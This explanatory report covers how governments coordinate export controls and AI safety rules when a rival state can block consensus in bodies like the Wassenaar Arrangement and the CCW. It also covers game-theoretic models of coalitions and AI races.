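# Building AI controls and safety rules when a rival state can block consensus

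## What is a consensus veto, and which bodies give one to a rival?

Governments limit the spread of weapons and the technology behind them partly through international bodies where they agree on common rules. Many of these bodies work by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no member objects. Any member can therefore veto a proposal because it opposes the proposal itself or is hostile to the states behind it. Artificial intelligence makes this problem more pressing because the states that would have to agree on rules for advanced chips, autonomous weapons or the most capable AI models include the United States, Russia and China.

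How much harm a veto causes depends on what the body does, and most of the bodies discussed here coordinate export controls. An export control is a national law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology leave the country. Some of the goods are weapons, but the harder cases are dual-use items, which are civilian goods or technologies that also have military or weapons uses, such as machine tools, lasers or fast processors. US law defines dual-use items somewhat more broadly, also including those with terrorist or law-enforcement uses (Casey 2023, *Export Controls—International Coordination*).

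Exporters and licensing officers use a control list, a technical catalogue of items, to find out what needs a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group maintains two such lists and words its dual-use entries narrowly, so that they cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients, whereas trade sanctions single out one state or end-user to change its behaviour, according to a 2026 backgrounder from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

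According to Casey, who wrote for the US Congress's research service, an export control is less effective if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere, and a country that acts alone may see its exporters lose business to foreign competitors. To avoid both outcomes, supplier states have set up four multilateral export control regimes, which are informal groups that agree on common control lists.

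### Consensus and the Security Council veto

Unlike a consensus veto, the veto in the UN Security Council belongs only to five states named in the UN Charter: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive resolution needs at least nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five. An abstention does not block a resolution, and the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

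Any member of a consensus body can block a decision, and can normally block procedural decisions too. Malta can stop a decision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, just as the United States can. Often there is no vote. The chair may ask whether anyone objects, or circulate a text that passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Wassenaar's members used the second method, called a "silence procedure", to amend one of their reporting templates in 2004, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record. They keep their deliberations confidential, so there is no public tally of who blocked what. Outsiders have to rely on officials' remarks and on what is missing from the published lists.

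### Who sits where

The table covers the four regimes and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The regimes' founding years come from SIPRI. Three of the member counts come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) website. The Australia Group's count comes from *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and the CCW's comes from *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list by the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

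| Body | Founded | Subject | Members | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; related dual-use items | 48 | Yes | Yes | Yes (2004) |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction; related items | 35 | Yes | Yes (1995) | No |
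| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; related dual-use items | 42 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1981 (opened for signature) | Conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately | 128 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States belongs to all five bodies, Russia to four and China to two. The Australia Group is the only one in which the United States and its allies decide without either Russia or China, though any one participant can still block a decision.

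### Where a member can block

A member can block at three points: the agenda, the text, and the admission of new members.

Blocking the agenda can stop a meeting before it reaches any substance. When the CCW's members met in November 2024, Russia blocked the adoption of the rules of procedure. Delegates spent much of the first day on the dispute before agreeing to continue informally, according to *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. At another annual meeting, Russia objected to the presence of observers. The whole session then ran informally, and states negotiated the outcome document behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The missile regime has the same weakness. The Arms Control Association's *The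 Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests deciding procedural questions by a majority or two-thirds vote instead of consensus, but members would need consensus to make that change.

A state can object to an entire proposal, a single list entry or one word. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new control list items in the three regimes it belongs to, and several major proposals have failed at Wassenaar since 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* recounts how Russia and other opponents in the CCW kept a group of government experts from submitting a report on its 2021 work on autonomous weapons. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

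Vetoes don't explain every delay in updating Wassenaar's control list. Adding a technology can take up to three years, partly because the members hold only one plenary meeting a year, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late-2024 analysis by the think tank CSIS. Members have also continued to update the list. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records new or revised controls agreed in 2022, 2023 and 2024, including some on supersonic flight technology and intrusion software. Russia has objected selectively, and its objections leave existing entries in place because removing an item also requires consensus.

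The consensus rule for admitting new members has worked in favour of the United States and its allies. Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Australia Group each require every current member to accept a newcomer. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the other three regimes during the same decade. According to SIPRI, those applications stalled because members were concerned about China's proliferation record, and China's interest then declined. China therefore has no veto in any of the three. Members of the CCW cannot keep a rival out this way, because any state may accede to the treaty.

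### Why Russia cannot be expelled from Wassenaar

In September 1995, Russia joined the talks that created the Wassenaar Arrangement, after the Western allies had dissolved CoCom, their Cold War committee for controlling exports to the Soviet bloc. The rules the founders then adopted cover decisions and admission but include no procedure for expelling or suspending a member. The founding text requires the consensus of the participating states for "all decisions in the framework of this Arrangement", with no exception for a state whose own membership is at issue.

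Russia would therefore have to consent to its own removal. Adding an expulsion clause to the rules would not help, since Russia could block that amendment too. CSIS reaches the same conclusion and expects Russia neither to vote itself out nor to leave, because membership gives it international status and a way to block proposals that would harm its interests. Trying to exclude Russia might also alienate other members, and the regime could lose several states instead of one. There are few precedents elsewhere. CSIS gives the example of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

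The other members could meet without Russia, but any agreement they reached would be only among themselves and would not change Wassenaar's list.

### What a veto stops, and what it leaves open

That alternative is more useful than it may sound, because none of the four regimes can legally bind its members. The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding", and the Nuclear Suppliers Group is voluntary. According to the Australia Group's *Introduction*, participants in that chemical and biological regime take on no legally binding obligations. Under Wassenaar, each state decides for itself whether to approve an export.

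A veto therefore keeps an item off the common list, but any member may still require its own national licences for that item. Several governments have done this with technologies they first discussed at Wassenaar. The common list is a minimum, and a fairly weak one. A footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list merely as a reference list to help in selecting goods.

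Still, a state that adds an item on its own loses some things that a common entry would have brought:

- **Wide adoption.** The EU builds its shared dual-use rules on the regimes' lists, and CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, all outside Wassenaar, adopt similar controls. Without a common entry, each government has to draft its own, and the versions may not match.
- **Warning about refused sales.** Wassenaar members report the licences they refuse for listed dual-use items. For the more sensitive ones, a member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years must tell everyone within 60 days. Members may share information about unlisted items if they wish, but these reporting duties do not apply.

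The CCW, by contrast, is a treaty whose protocols bind the states that accept them. A veto prevents the members from adopting a new protocol, although each state remains free to restrict its own weapons. Acting alone probably achieves less here than in export control, because a state that gives up a weapon by itself constrains only its own forces, whereas a supplier that tightens its licensing can still deny something to a buyer, at least while the buyer has no other supplier.

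### Which state is the rival?

A "rival" can mean either the state that blocks a rule or the state whose access to technology the rule would limit. At Wassenaar these are different countries. Russia blocks rules, but China is the main target of controls on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. According to SIPRI, the United States has placed a widening set of restrictions on the transfer of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018. China is outside Wassenaar and has no say in its decisions.

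Removing the Russian veto would therefore solve only part of the problem. Wassenaar's founding text provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". If Russia dropped its objections, the members could agree on a common entry for a given type of chip. But each would still decide for itself whether to license a sale to a Chinese buyer, so governments that disagree about China could still make different decisions.

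Washington's position is less comfortable in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where Russia and China both participate and either can block decisions. In the CCW, all three powers can block, and the United States has done so. The Arms Control Association lists the United States and Russia among the states that have impeded binding limits on autonomous weapons, and the title of Løvold's report on the November 2026 conference also names both. For a government that wants a treaty on such weapons, the United States is one of the obstacles. Beijing may see the existing members of three regimes as the blockers, because they have left China's applications pending for years.

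A powerful member can also weaken a regime by participating less, even if it never objects to a proposal. SIPRI notes that in March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contact with foreign governments. Bypassing a Russian veto does little to replace the expertise and political weight lost when the United States is absent.

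### Three ways to respond

Governments that cannot obtain consensus have three main responses.

A *plurilateral agreement* is an arrangement that some members of a larger body make among themselves, outside its joint decision process. For example, if Russia blocked a chip entry from the shared Wassenaar list, several other members might add the same entry to their national lists. The term has no settled meaning. Casey applies it to any restricted group of two or more countries that coordinates its controls, whether or not it grew out of a larger body.

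A *minilateral coalition* is a small group chosen because its members hold most of the capability to make the controlled item. It may leave out most of a regime's members and include an outsider such as Taiwan, which manufactures many of the most advanced chips but does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The *expansion of an existing regime* means adding new items, subjects or members to a body that already works. In 1992, for example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted guidelines for dual-use items after a state had used unlisted ones in a secret nuclear weapons programme. The same year, the MTCR extended its remit from missiles for nuclear weapons to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Governments don't have to build a new institution, but the consensus rule still applies, so expansion can succeed only if the rival is outside the regime or is willing to let the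 change through.

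## When can a coalition succeed without the rival?

States that leave a rival out of their negotiations can usually agree on something. Whether the agreement works depends on what the rival can still do from outside and whether the members stick to it. Political scientists and economists have modelled both problems for decades, mostly for fisheries, pollution and trade. Much of their work also applies to technology controls, although some of the more hopeful results depend on conditions that export controls don't meet.

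### How one reluctant state limits the rest

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal explained why international agreements tend to be weak. Underdal assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state it would apply to, and that each state judges options only by their expected consequences for itself. Under these assumptions, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Scholars call this the law of the least ambitious programme. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz argue that it holds in fewer situations than its users often suppose.

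Suppose three states are negotiating how strictly to control a technology. On their scale, 0 means no common control, which is where they start, and higher numbers mean stricter rules. Their preferred levels are 8, 7 and 2. Assume that each state dislikes a rule that is too strict exactly as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. The state that prefers 2 then likes 4 no better than 0, and it will reject anything above 4. Under a consensus rule, nothing above 4 can pass, even though the other two would accept levels up to 16 and 14. If the reluctant state preferred 0, nothing would pass, because any control would leave it worse off.

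In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) developed a more general theory of such blockages, mainly to compare national governments. A "veto player" is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The theory's central concept is the "winset", the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Here the winset runs from 0 to 4, and it is empty if the reluctant state wants no control. The winset shrinks as the players' preferences move apart, and adding veto players can shrink it but never enlarge it.

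Tsebelis (2000) showed in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that a player whose position lies between those of two others is "absorbed", meaning that its veto doesn't affect which outcomes are possible. The state that prefers 7 is in this position. If it left the talks, the remaining two still couldn't agree on anything above 4. If the state that prefers 2 left, the other two could agree on anything up to 14. Removing a member therefore doesn't always make agreement easier. Dropping Malta from Wassenaar would achieve little if Malta's views lie between those of Russia and the United States.

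Even under consensus, the reluctant state doesn't always get the level it likes best. Suppose the proposals are levels 3 and 2, and all three states prefer either one to no control. If the group votes on 3 first, the reluctant state can reject it, knowing that the others will then accept 2. If the group votes on 2 first, the stricter states can reject it, knowing that the reluctant state will then accept 3. Hovi and Sprinz use a similar example to show that the more ambitious proposal can win because of the order of voting.

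The outcome also depends on what happens when talks fail. Underdal's law assumes that each state then goes back to deciding for itself, as Wassenaar members do when they cannot agree to list a new item. But if the group has already adopted a rule, failure to agree leaves that rule in place. Once the three states have settled on 3, the one that prefers 2 cannot bring the level down, because the other two will object. Hovi and Sprinz point to the UN sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions at the start, but once they were adopted, any permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their removal.

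The strict states can also offer compensation in exchange for consent. European talks in the 1980s on pollution from large combustion plants also required unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least ambitious party. Other governments compensated Britain's allies in the negotiations until it stood alone, and it eventually made concessions. Isolation probably puts less pressure on a government that most other members already sanction, such as Russia at Wassenaar.

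In 1998 Underdal added the qualification that only "pivotal" states, those that an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. A rival may therefore be able to block a policy inside a consensus body but not outside it. Even if other states can sign an agreement without the rival, the rival may still be able to ruin its results. Much of the dispute over small coalitions is about how often this happens.

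### Starting with the willing

The two stricter states could leave the talks, agree on 7 between themselves, and invite others to join on those terms. A state whose ideal is 5 would accept, since 7 is 2 away from its ideal and no control is 5 away. So would any other state with an ideal above 3.5. The state that prefers 2 and a rival that prefers 0 would stay out, but neither could lower the level for the members.

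Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, made the general case for starting small, looking at an organisation's admission standards and the order and speed with which it admits candidates. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their model with eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, that choose a single policy by majority vote. If all eleven join at once, they will adopt the policy preferred by the sixth state, which is the median. If the five most cooperative states start alone, they will adopt the third state's preferred policy, which is a much deeper commitment. The founders can then admit each of the others once it becomes more willing to cooperate.

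A consensus rule gives early founders a further advantage, because a newcomer that accepts level 7 cannot lower it later without their consent. But the newcomer can block any increase. A coalition that controls a fast-moving technology has to revise its list often, so this could recreate the original problem within a few years. The founders therefore have good reason to agree on some form of majority voting before they admit anyone. The European Community's experience suggests how much a voting rule can matter. According to Tsebelis, after the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting among ministers, the Community passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market within five years. However, members may not use majority voting even when the rules allow it. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, formal rules require unanimity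 or consensus in 47% of cases, but members use one or the other in 79%.

Gilligan accepts the reasoning for starting small but thinks it applies to fewer problems than its supporters claim. Gilligan argues that small groups cooperate more deeply only if every member has to adopt the same policy. For example, two states might want to clean up a shared body of water that a third doesn't much care about. The two can set low pollution limits for themselves and a higher one for the third. They would gain nothing by raising their own limits to attract the third state, because it wants permission to pollute and has no wish for its neighbours to do the same.

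Gilligan also gives a numerical example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. If the four exclude it, the total is about 3.5. The fifth state goes back to emitting 2 units, and the other four's combined emissions rise from about 0.8 to 1.5 because each gets less in return for its own cuts.

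This is a strong argument against excluding a state merely because it is reluctant, but it is weaker when the state is hostile. In Gilligan's model every state would like the others to pollute less, so even the most reluctant has something to gain from a deal. The fifth state would do better by staying out while the others cut, but it signs because the model assumes that one refusal stops the treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate. A real coalition that intends to go ahead even if a state refuses has given up that leverage.

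Another difficulty is that Gilligan's reply works better for problems in which each state's restraint has value by itself than for export controls. When one state pollutes more than its neighbours, their cuts still do some good. But suppliers may all be content with an agreement that lets them keep different licensing policies, and the buyer may still get everything it wants from the lenient ones unless they have little to sell.

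Research on actual agreements hasn't settled whether wider participation makes them shallower. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states do sign shallower first agreements, because their preferences differ more, but expect the effect to disappear in follow-up agreements. That would fit the advice to start small and expand later. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) consider the idea of a trade-off too simple and probably misleading, because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. A technology coalition might ask for identical control lists but let each government choose its penalties.

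### Why members may leave

No court or police force can make states comply with an agreement after they sign it, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, that is, each member must find it worthwhile to stay. The economist Scott Barrett studied how large a self-enforcing coalition can become. A chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) applies his model to ten identical countries that share an environmental resource.

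Each country's net benefit is *wQ − cq²/2*, where *q* is the country's own effort to reduce pollution and *Q* is the total effort of all ten countries. The number *w* is what each unit of total effort is worth to a country, and *c* determines how quickly the cost of its own effort rises. Each country outside the agreement chooses the effort that maximizes its own net benefit, while members choose effort levels that maximize their combined net benefit. The results below use *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25.

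| Number of members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A coalition of four is unstable because each member earns 5,600 but would earn 6,200 if it left and the other three carried on. A coalition of three is stable because a country that left would earn 4,600, the same as it earns by staying, but it captures only about 12% of the gain that all ten countries could achieve together. Full cooperation is the least stable arrangement, because a country that left the other nine would raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600.

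The number three comes from this particular formula. With other formulas, the stable coalition ranges from no countries to all of them, though large coalitions form mostly when cooperation adds little. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about resources that many countries share, even when countries interact repeatedly. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found with a different model that the limit depends heavily on the problem. Full cooperation can be impossible to sustain among three countries for some problems but sustainable among 200 for others. A later paper, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, describes conditions in which a small coalition whose members cooperate only partially can grow into a large one.

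The assumption of ten identical countries is too pessimistic for technology controls, because three countries that host nearly all the suppliers of an essential machine make a much stronger coalition than three average ones. Such a minilateral coalition avoids much of Barrett's problem with large numbers. Its members may still leave, however, because the better the coalition works, the more a member can gain by leaving.

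Barrett's outsiders value the cleaner environment and hope that others will pay for it. A hostile rival may not value the coalition's goal at all, in which case better membership terms will not persuade it to join.

### Denying a technology to a buyer

As an illustration, suppose a country wants to buy 100 machines a year. Members of a coalition can supply 90 and outsiders can supply 10. Without controls, the buyer gets all 100. If every member refuses to sell, it gets 10. If one member that can supply 40 machines sells anyway, it gets 50.

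The coalition can succeed without a rival that makes few of the machines. If outsiders could supply 60 of the 100 machines a buyer wants, instead of 10, even perfectly disciplined members could deny it no more than 40. The excluded state's production capacity therefore matters more than its hostility. If the rival is the buyer, the suppliers don't need its consent. For example, a handful of states can withhold almost the entire supply of the machines used to make advanced chips, a position known as a chokepoint.

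Refusals to sell work less well over time because the buyer can learn to make its own machines. For example, its output might start at zero and grow by 10 machines a year.

| Year | Buyer's own output | Machines obtained if all members refuse | Machines obtained if one member sells 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

If every member enforces the control, the coalition denies the buyer 450 of the 1,000 machines it wants over the decade, and the effect lasts nine years. One defector cuts the number denied by two-thirds, to 150, and the effect is gone by the sixth year. The defection looks tolerable in the first year because the buyer still goes without half of its machines.

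The example leaves out several factors that could make the control more or less effective. A buyer cut off from foreign machines has more reason to invest in its own, so the control may speed up the erosion. The home-made machines may also be worse than the imports, so counting them as equal would understate the control's effect. And a government that obtains only 10 machines can reserve them for its armed forces, so a coalition that denies 90% of the machines may slow the buyer's civilian industry a great deal but have little effect on its weapons programmes.

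The defector's reward is also largest when every other member enforces the control, since the buyer then has 90 unfilled orders and few other suppliers. Members face the same temptation in Barrett's model, except that here the defector earns money from the sale as well as avoiding a cost. Members can reduce the temptation by compensating those that lose the most business, or by ensuring that no single member has enough capacity to undo the control.

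### Making development safe

Some rules aim to make everyone who develops a technology do so carefully. Suppose five developers each have a 5% risk of causing a serious accident that would harm people everywhere. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

Four of the developers now form a coalition and cut their own risks to 1% each. The chance of at least one accident falls to 8.7% if the fifth carries on as before, and to 4.9% if it joins them. The four can therefore achieve nearly four-fifths of the reduction that all five would achieve together. They cannot achieve all of it alone, because the fifth developer's 5% risk would remain even if they eliminated their own.

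The outsider may also take the others' caution as a chance to get ahead. If its own risk rises to 20% as a result, the overall chance of an accident is 23.2%, slightly worse than with no agreement. The break-even point is a risk of about 19.4% for the outsider. If its risk rises only to 10%, the overall chance is 13.5%, and part of the gain remains. These numbers are again illustrative, and the assumption of independence is a strong one, because real developers borrow each other's methods and may well make the same mistakes.

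An export control needs only the states that supply the technology, so a coalition can leave out a rival that supplies none of it without weakening the control. Safety rules are different because safe development depends on every state able to develop the technology. If the rival can build the dangerous technology itself, its conduct affects everyone's safety whether or not it joins the coalition. Moving to another forum can remove the rival's formal veto, but it does not change how much of the risk comes from that rival. Proposals for safety coalitions on frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, all face this difficulty.

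The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an extreme version in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), where the weakest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets. An example is a sea wall in which each landowner maintains one stretch. Each individual "has a veto on the total", but people neglect a shared good less under this rule because they know that others cannot make up for their own failure. The five developers' situation is less extreme, since each one's caution helps a little whatever the others do. But an outsider that fears the accident has a similar reason to be careful, provided that it fears the accident more than it wants to win.

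Researchers who study AI races disagree mainly about whether the rival will be careful. In an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)*, each competitor's score is its capability minus its level of safety. A competitor that cuts safety improves its chance of winning and encourages the others to cut safety too. The same reasoning might also favour a coalition, because if four developers slow down to take precautions, the fifth needs fewer shortcuts to keep up.

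A competitor that is behind may race even if the leader pauses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider losing control of the technology bad enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. In a third case, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. In the remaining case, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. This is the case in which the fifth developer's risk rises.

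Models also differ on whether a greater danger makes restraint more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it doesn't. A disaster that would hurt every player equally cancels out of each player's calculation, so they race however bad it would be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

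Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives a condition under which two evenly matched firms are better off keeping pace with safety than racing ahead of it. The rate of disaster while racing must be at least *(1 − g)(α − β)*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and *α − β* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. For instance, if safety progresses at half the firms' top speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, the firms are better off holding back once the disaster rate from racing reaches about 10% a year. Faster safety research lowers the threshold because firms that wait for it give up less profit.

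The two results seem to differ because of what a player can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger to itself, so the size of the danger affects its choice. Each of the five developers can also reduce its own danger by holding back, and the last one to join would cut the overall risk from 8.7% to 4.9%. A rival that believed such numbers would have a selfish reason to take precautions even without signing an agreement. That reason would be much weaker if the rival thought others would cause the disaster anyway.

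Only the leader creates risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas all five developers do in the worked example. If the leader-only version is closer to the truth, a coalition well ahead of its rival can do a great deal to reduce risk on its own, at least until the rival catches up. Its members would also need to know how far behind the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other side responds. They studied companies but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

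A coalition might avoid the problem by denying the outsider what it needs to develop the technology. If only the other four developers remained, each with a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 3.9%, lower than if all five cooperated. The coalition would then depend on its suppliers refusing to sell, and on how long the outsider took to replace them. If the outsider did replace them, it would become a developer with no safety agreement in place and less reason to trust the states that had tried to stop it.

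## How do states adopt the same controls after a veto?

Since 2022, many members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have used their own laws to adopt technology controls that Russia blocked from the common list. The regime has continued to meet and revise that list despite Russia's veto.

### Wassenaar's record since 2022

The diplomat who chairs the Wassenaar Arrangement's annual plenary publishes a short summary of the year's results. The table combines the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) with the corresponding statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

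| Year | New controls named | Existing entries changed (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers, some lasers, satellite navigation jammers |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, optical sensors, encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for producing metal alloy powders | Directed-energy weapons, coated substrates for chipmaking |
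| 2025 | None | Lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes, ceramic composites |

In 2025, the members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. That was the only one of the four years for which the chair named no new control. The chairs give examples rather than full lists, so they may have left out a minor addition, but the European Commission also saw progress slowing. The memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour since it invaded Ukraine.

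The chairs' statements do not list the proposals that failed. According to SIPRI, members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which governments later adopted on their own. In 2024 Russia accepted a control on technology for making the metal powders that advanced 3D printers use, but a control on the printers themselves apparently failed and later appeared in national lists.

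The members were due to hold their next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair. As of 5 December, they did not appear to have published an outcome.

### The 2022 coalition against Russia

States first tried controls outside the regimes on a large scale in 2022. On 24 February, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced licence requirements for most dual-use exports to Russia, from chips and computers to lasers and aircraft parts, and said it would refuse most applications. It also imposed an extraterritorial control, a national rule covering foreign firms' sales of goods that contain or depend on that nation's technology. A factory in Asia that made chips with American equipment could now need a US licence to sell them to Russia.

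The United States exempted countries that adopted similar controls, so firms there applied to their own governments for licences instead of to Washington. The 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom qualified at once. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland had joined by April, bringing the total to 37. Russia could not veto the controls because the coalition did not adopt them through Wassenaar.

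The controls sharply reduced Russia's supply of chips at first. In June 2022, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said that worldwide chip exports to Russia had fallen by about 90%. But Russia found other supply routes. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics later calculated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods most important to its weapons were only about 10% below pre-sanctions levels.

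WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that a 2025 research briefing for the European Parliament found the same problem. Investigators who examined Russian weapons found American components most often, along with parts from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU countries. The parts travelled through intermediaries in places such as China, Hong Kong, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. After one night of strikes in October 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia had used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, or almost 190 each.

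These counts do not show when Russia bought the parts or how much it paid, and some may come from stocks that predate the controls. Still, they suggest that the main weakness was resale through third countries. A common Wassenaar entry might not have helped much, since Türkiye is a member and still served as a route. The EU has tried to close such routes by naming the firms involved. In 2026 it adopted a package aimed at almost 1,600 people and entities in Russia's military industry and its supply chains, according to *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced trade restrictions on another 15 Russian entities that November.

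The coalition's members also agreed on whom to target, an advantage that few technology controls have. In that respect, their measures resembled sanctions, whereas a control on quantum computers normally names no target. Even where governments agree on a target, the agreement may not last. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that Western states coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 after US policy changed.

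### From blocked draft to national law

Technical specialists negotiate the wording of each proposed entry on the Wassenaar list. They decide which machines to cover and where to set the performance threshold, aiming to control the goods that matter to armed forces without burdening ordinary trade. If Russia then objects, the entry stays off the common list. The other governments still have a text that most of them can accept, and each can adopt it through its own lawmaking procedure.

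States also have reason to move at about the same time. According to CSIS, when Norway introduced its controls in 2024, it argued that effective control depends on as many countries as possible adopting the same rules.

The entry on quantum computers shows how closely the national texts can match. These machines can do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful enough one could break widely used encryption. The British, American and EU entries all start at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate on a standard two-qubit operation is 1 in 10,000 or lower. The error limit loosens in steps as the number of qubits rises, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. The ministries are very unlikely to have arrived at the same scale independently.

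The 2024 dates in the next table come from CSIS's timeline, and the final row shows when the EU's common list took effect.

| Date | Government | Other technologies in the same update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France | Advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Semiconductors |
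| 6 September 2024 | United States | Chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around transistor technology, additive manufacturing |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Chipmaking and testing equipment, advanced computing chips, additive manufacturing |

Gate-all-around transistors, listed in the American row, are designed for the most advanced chips. Their gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side.

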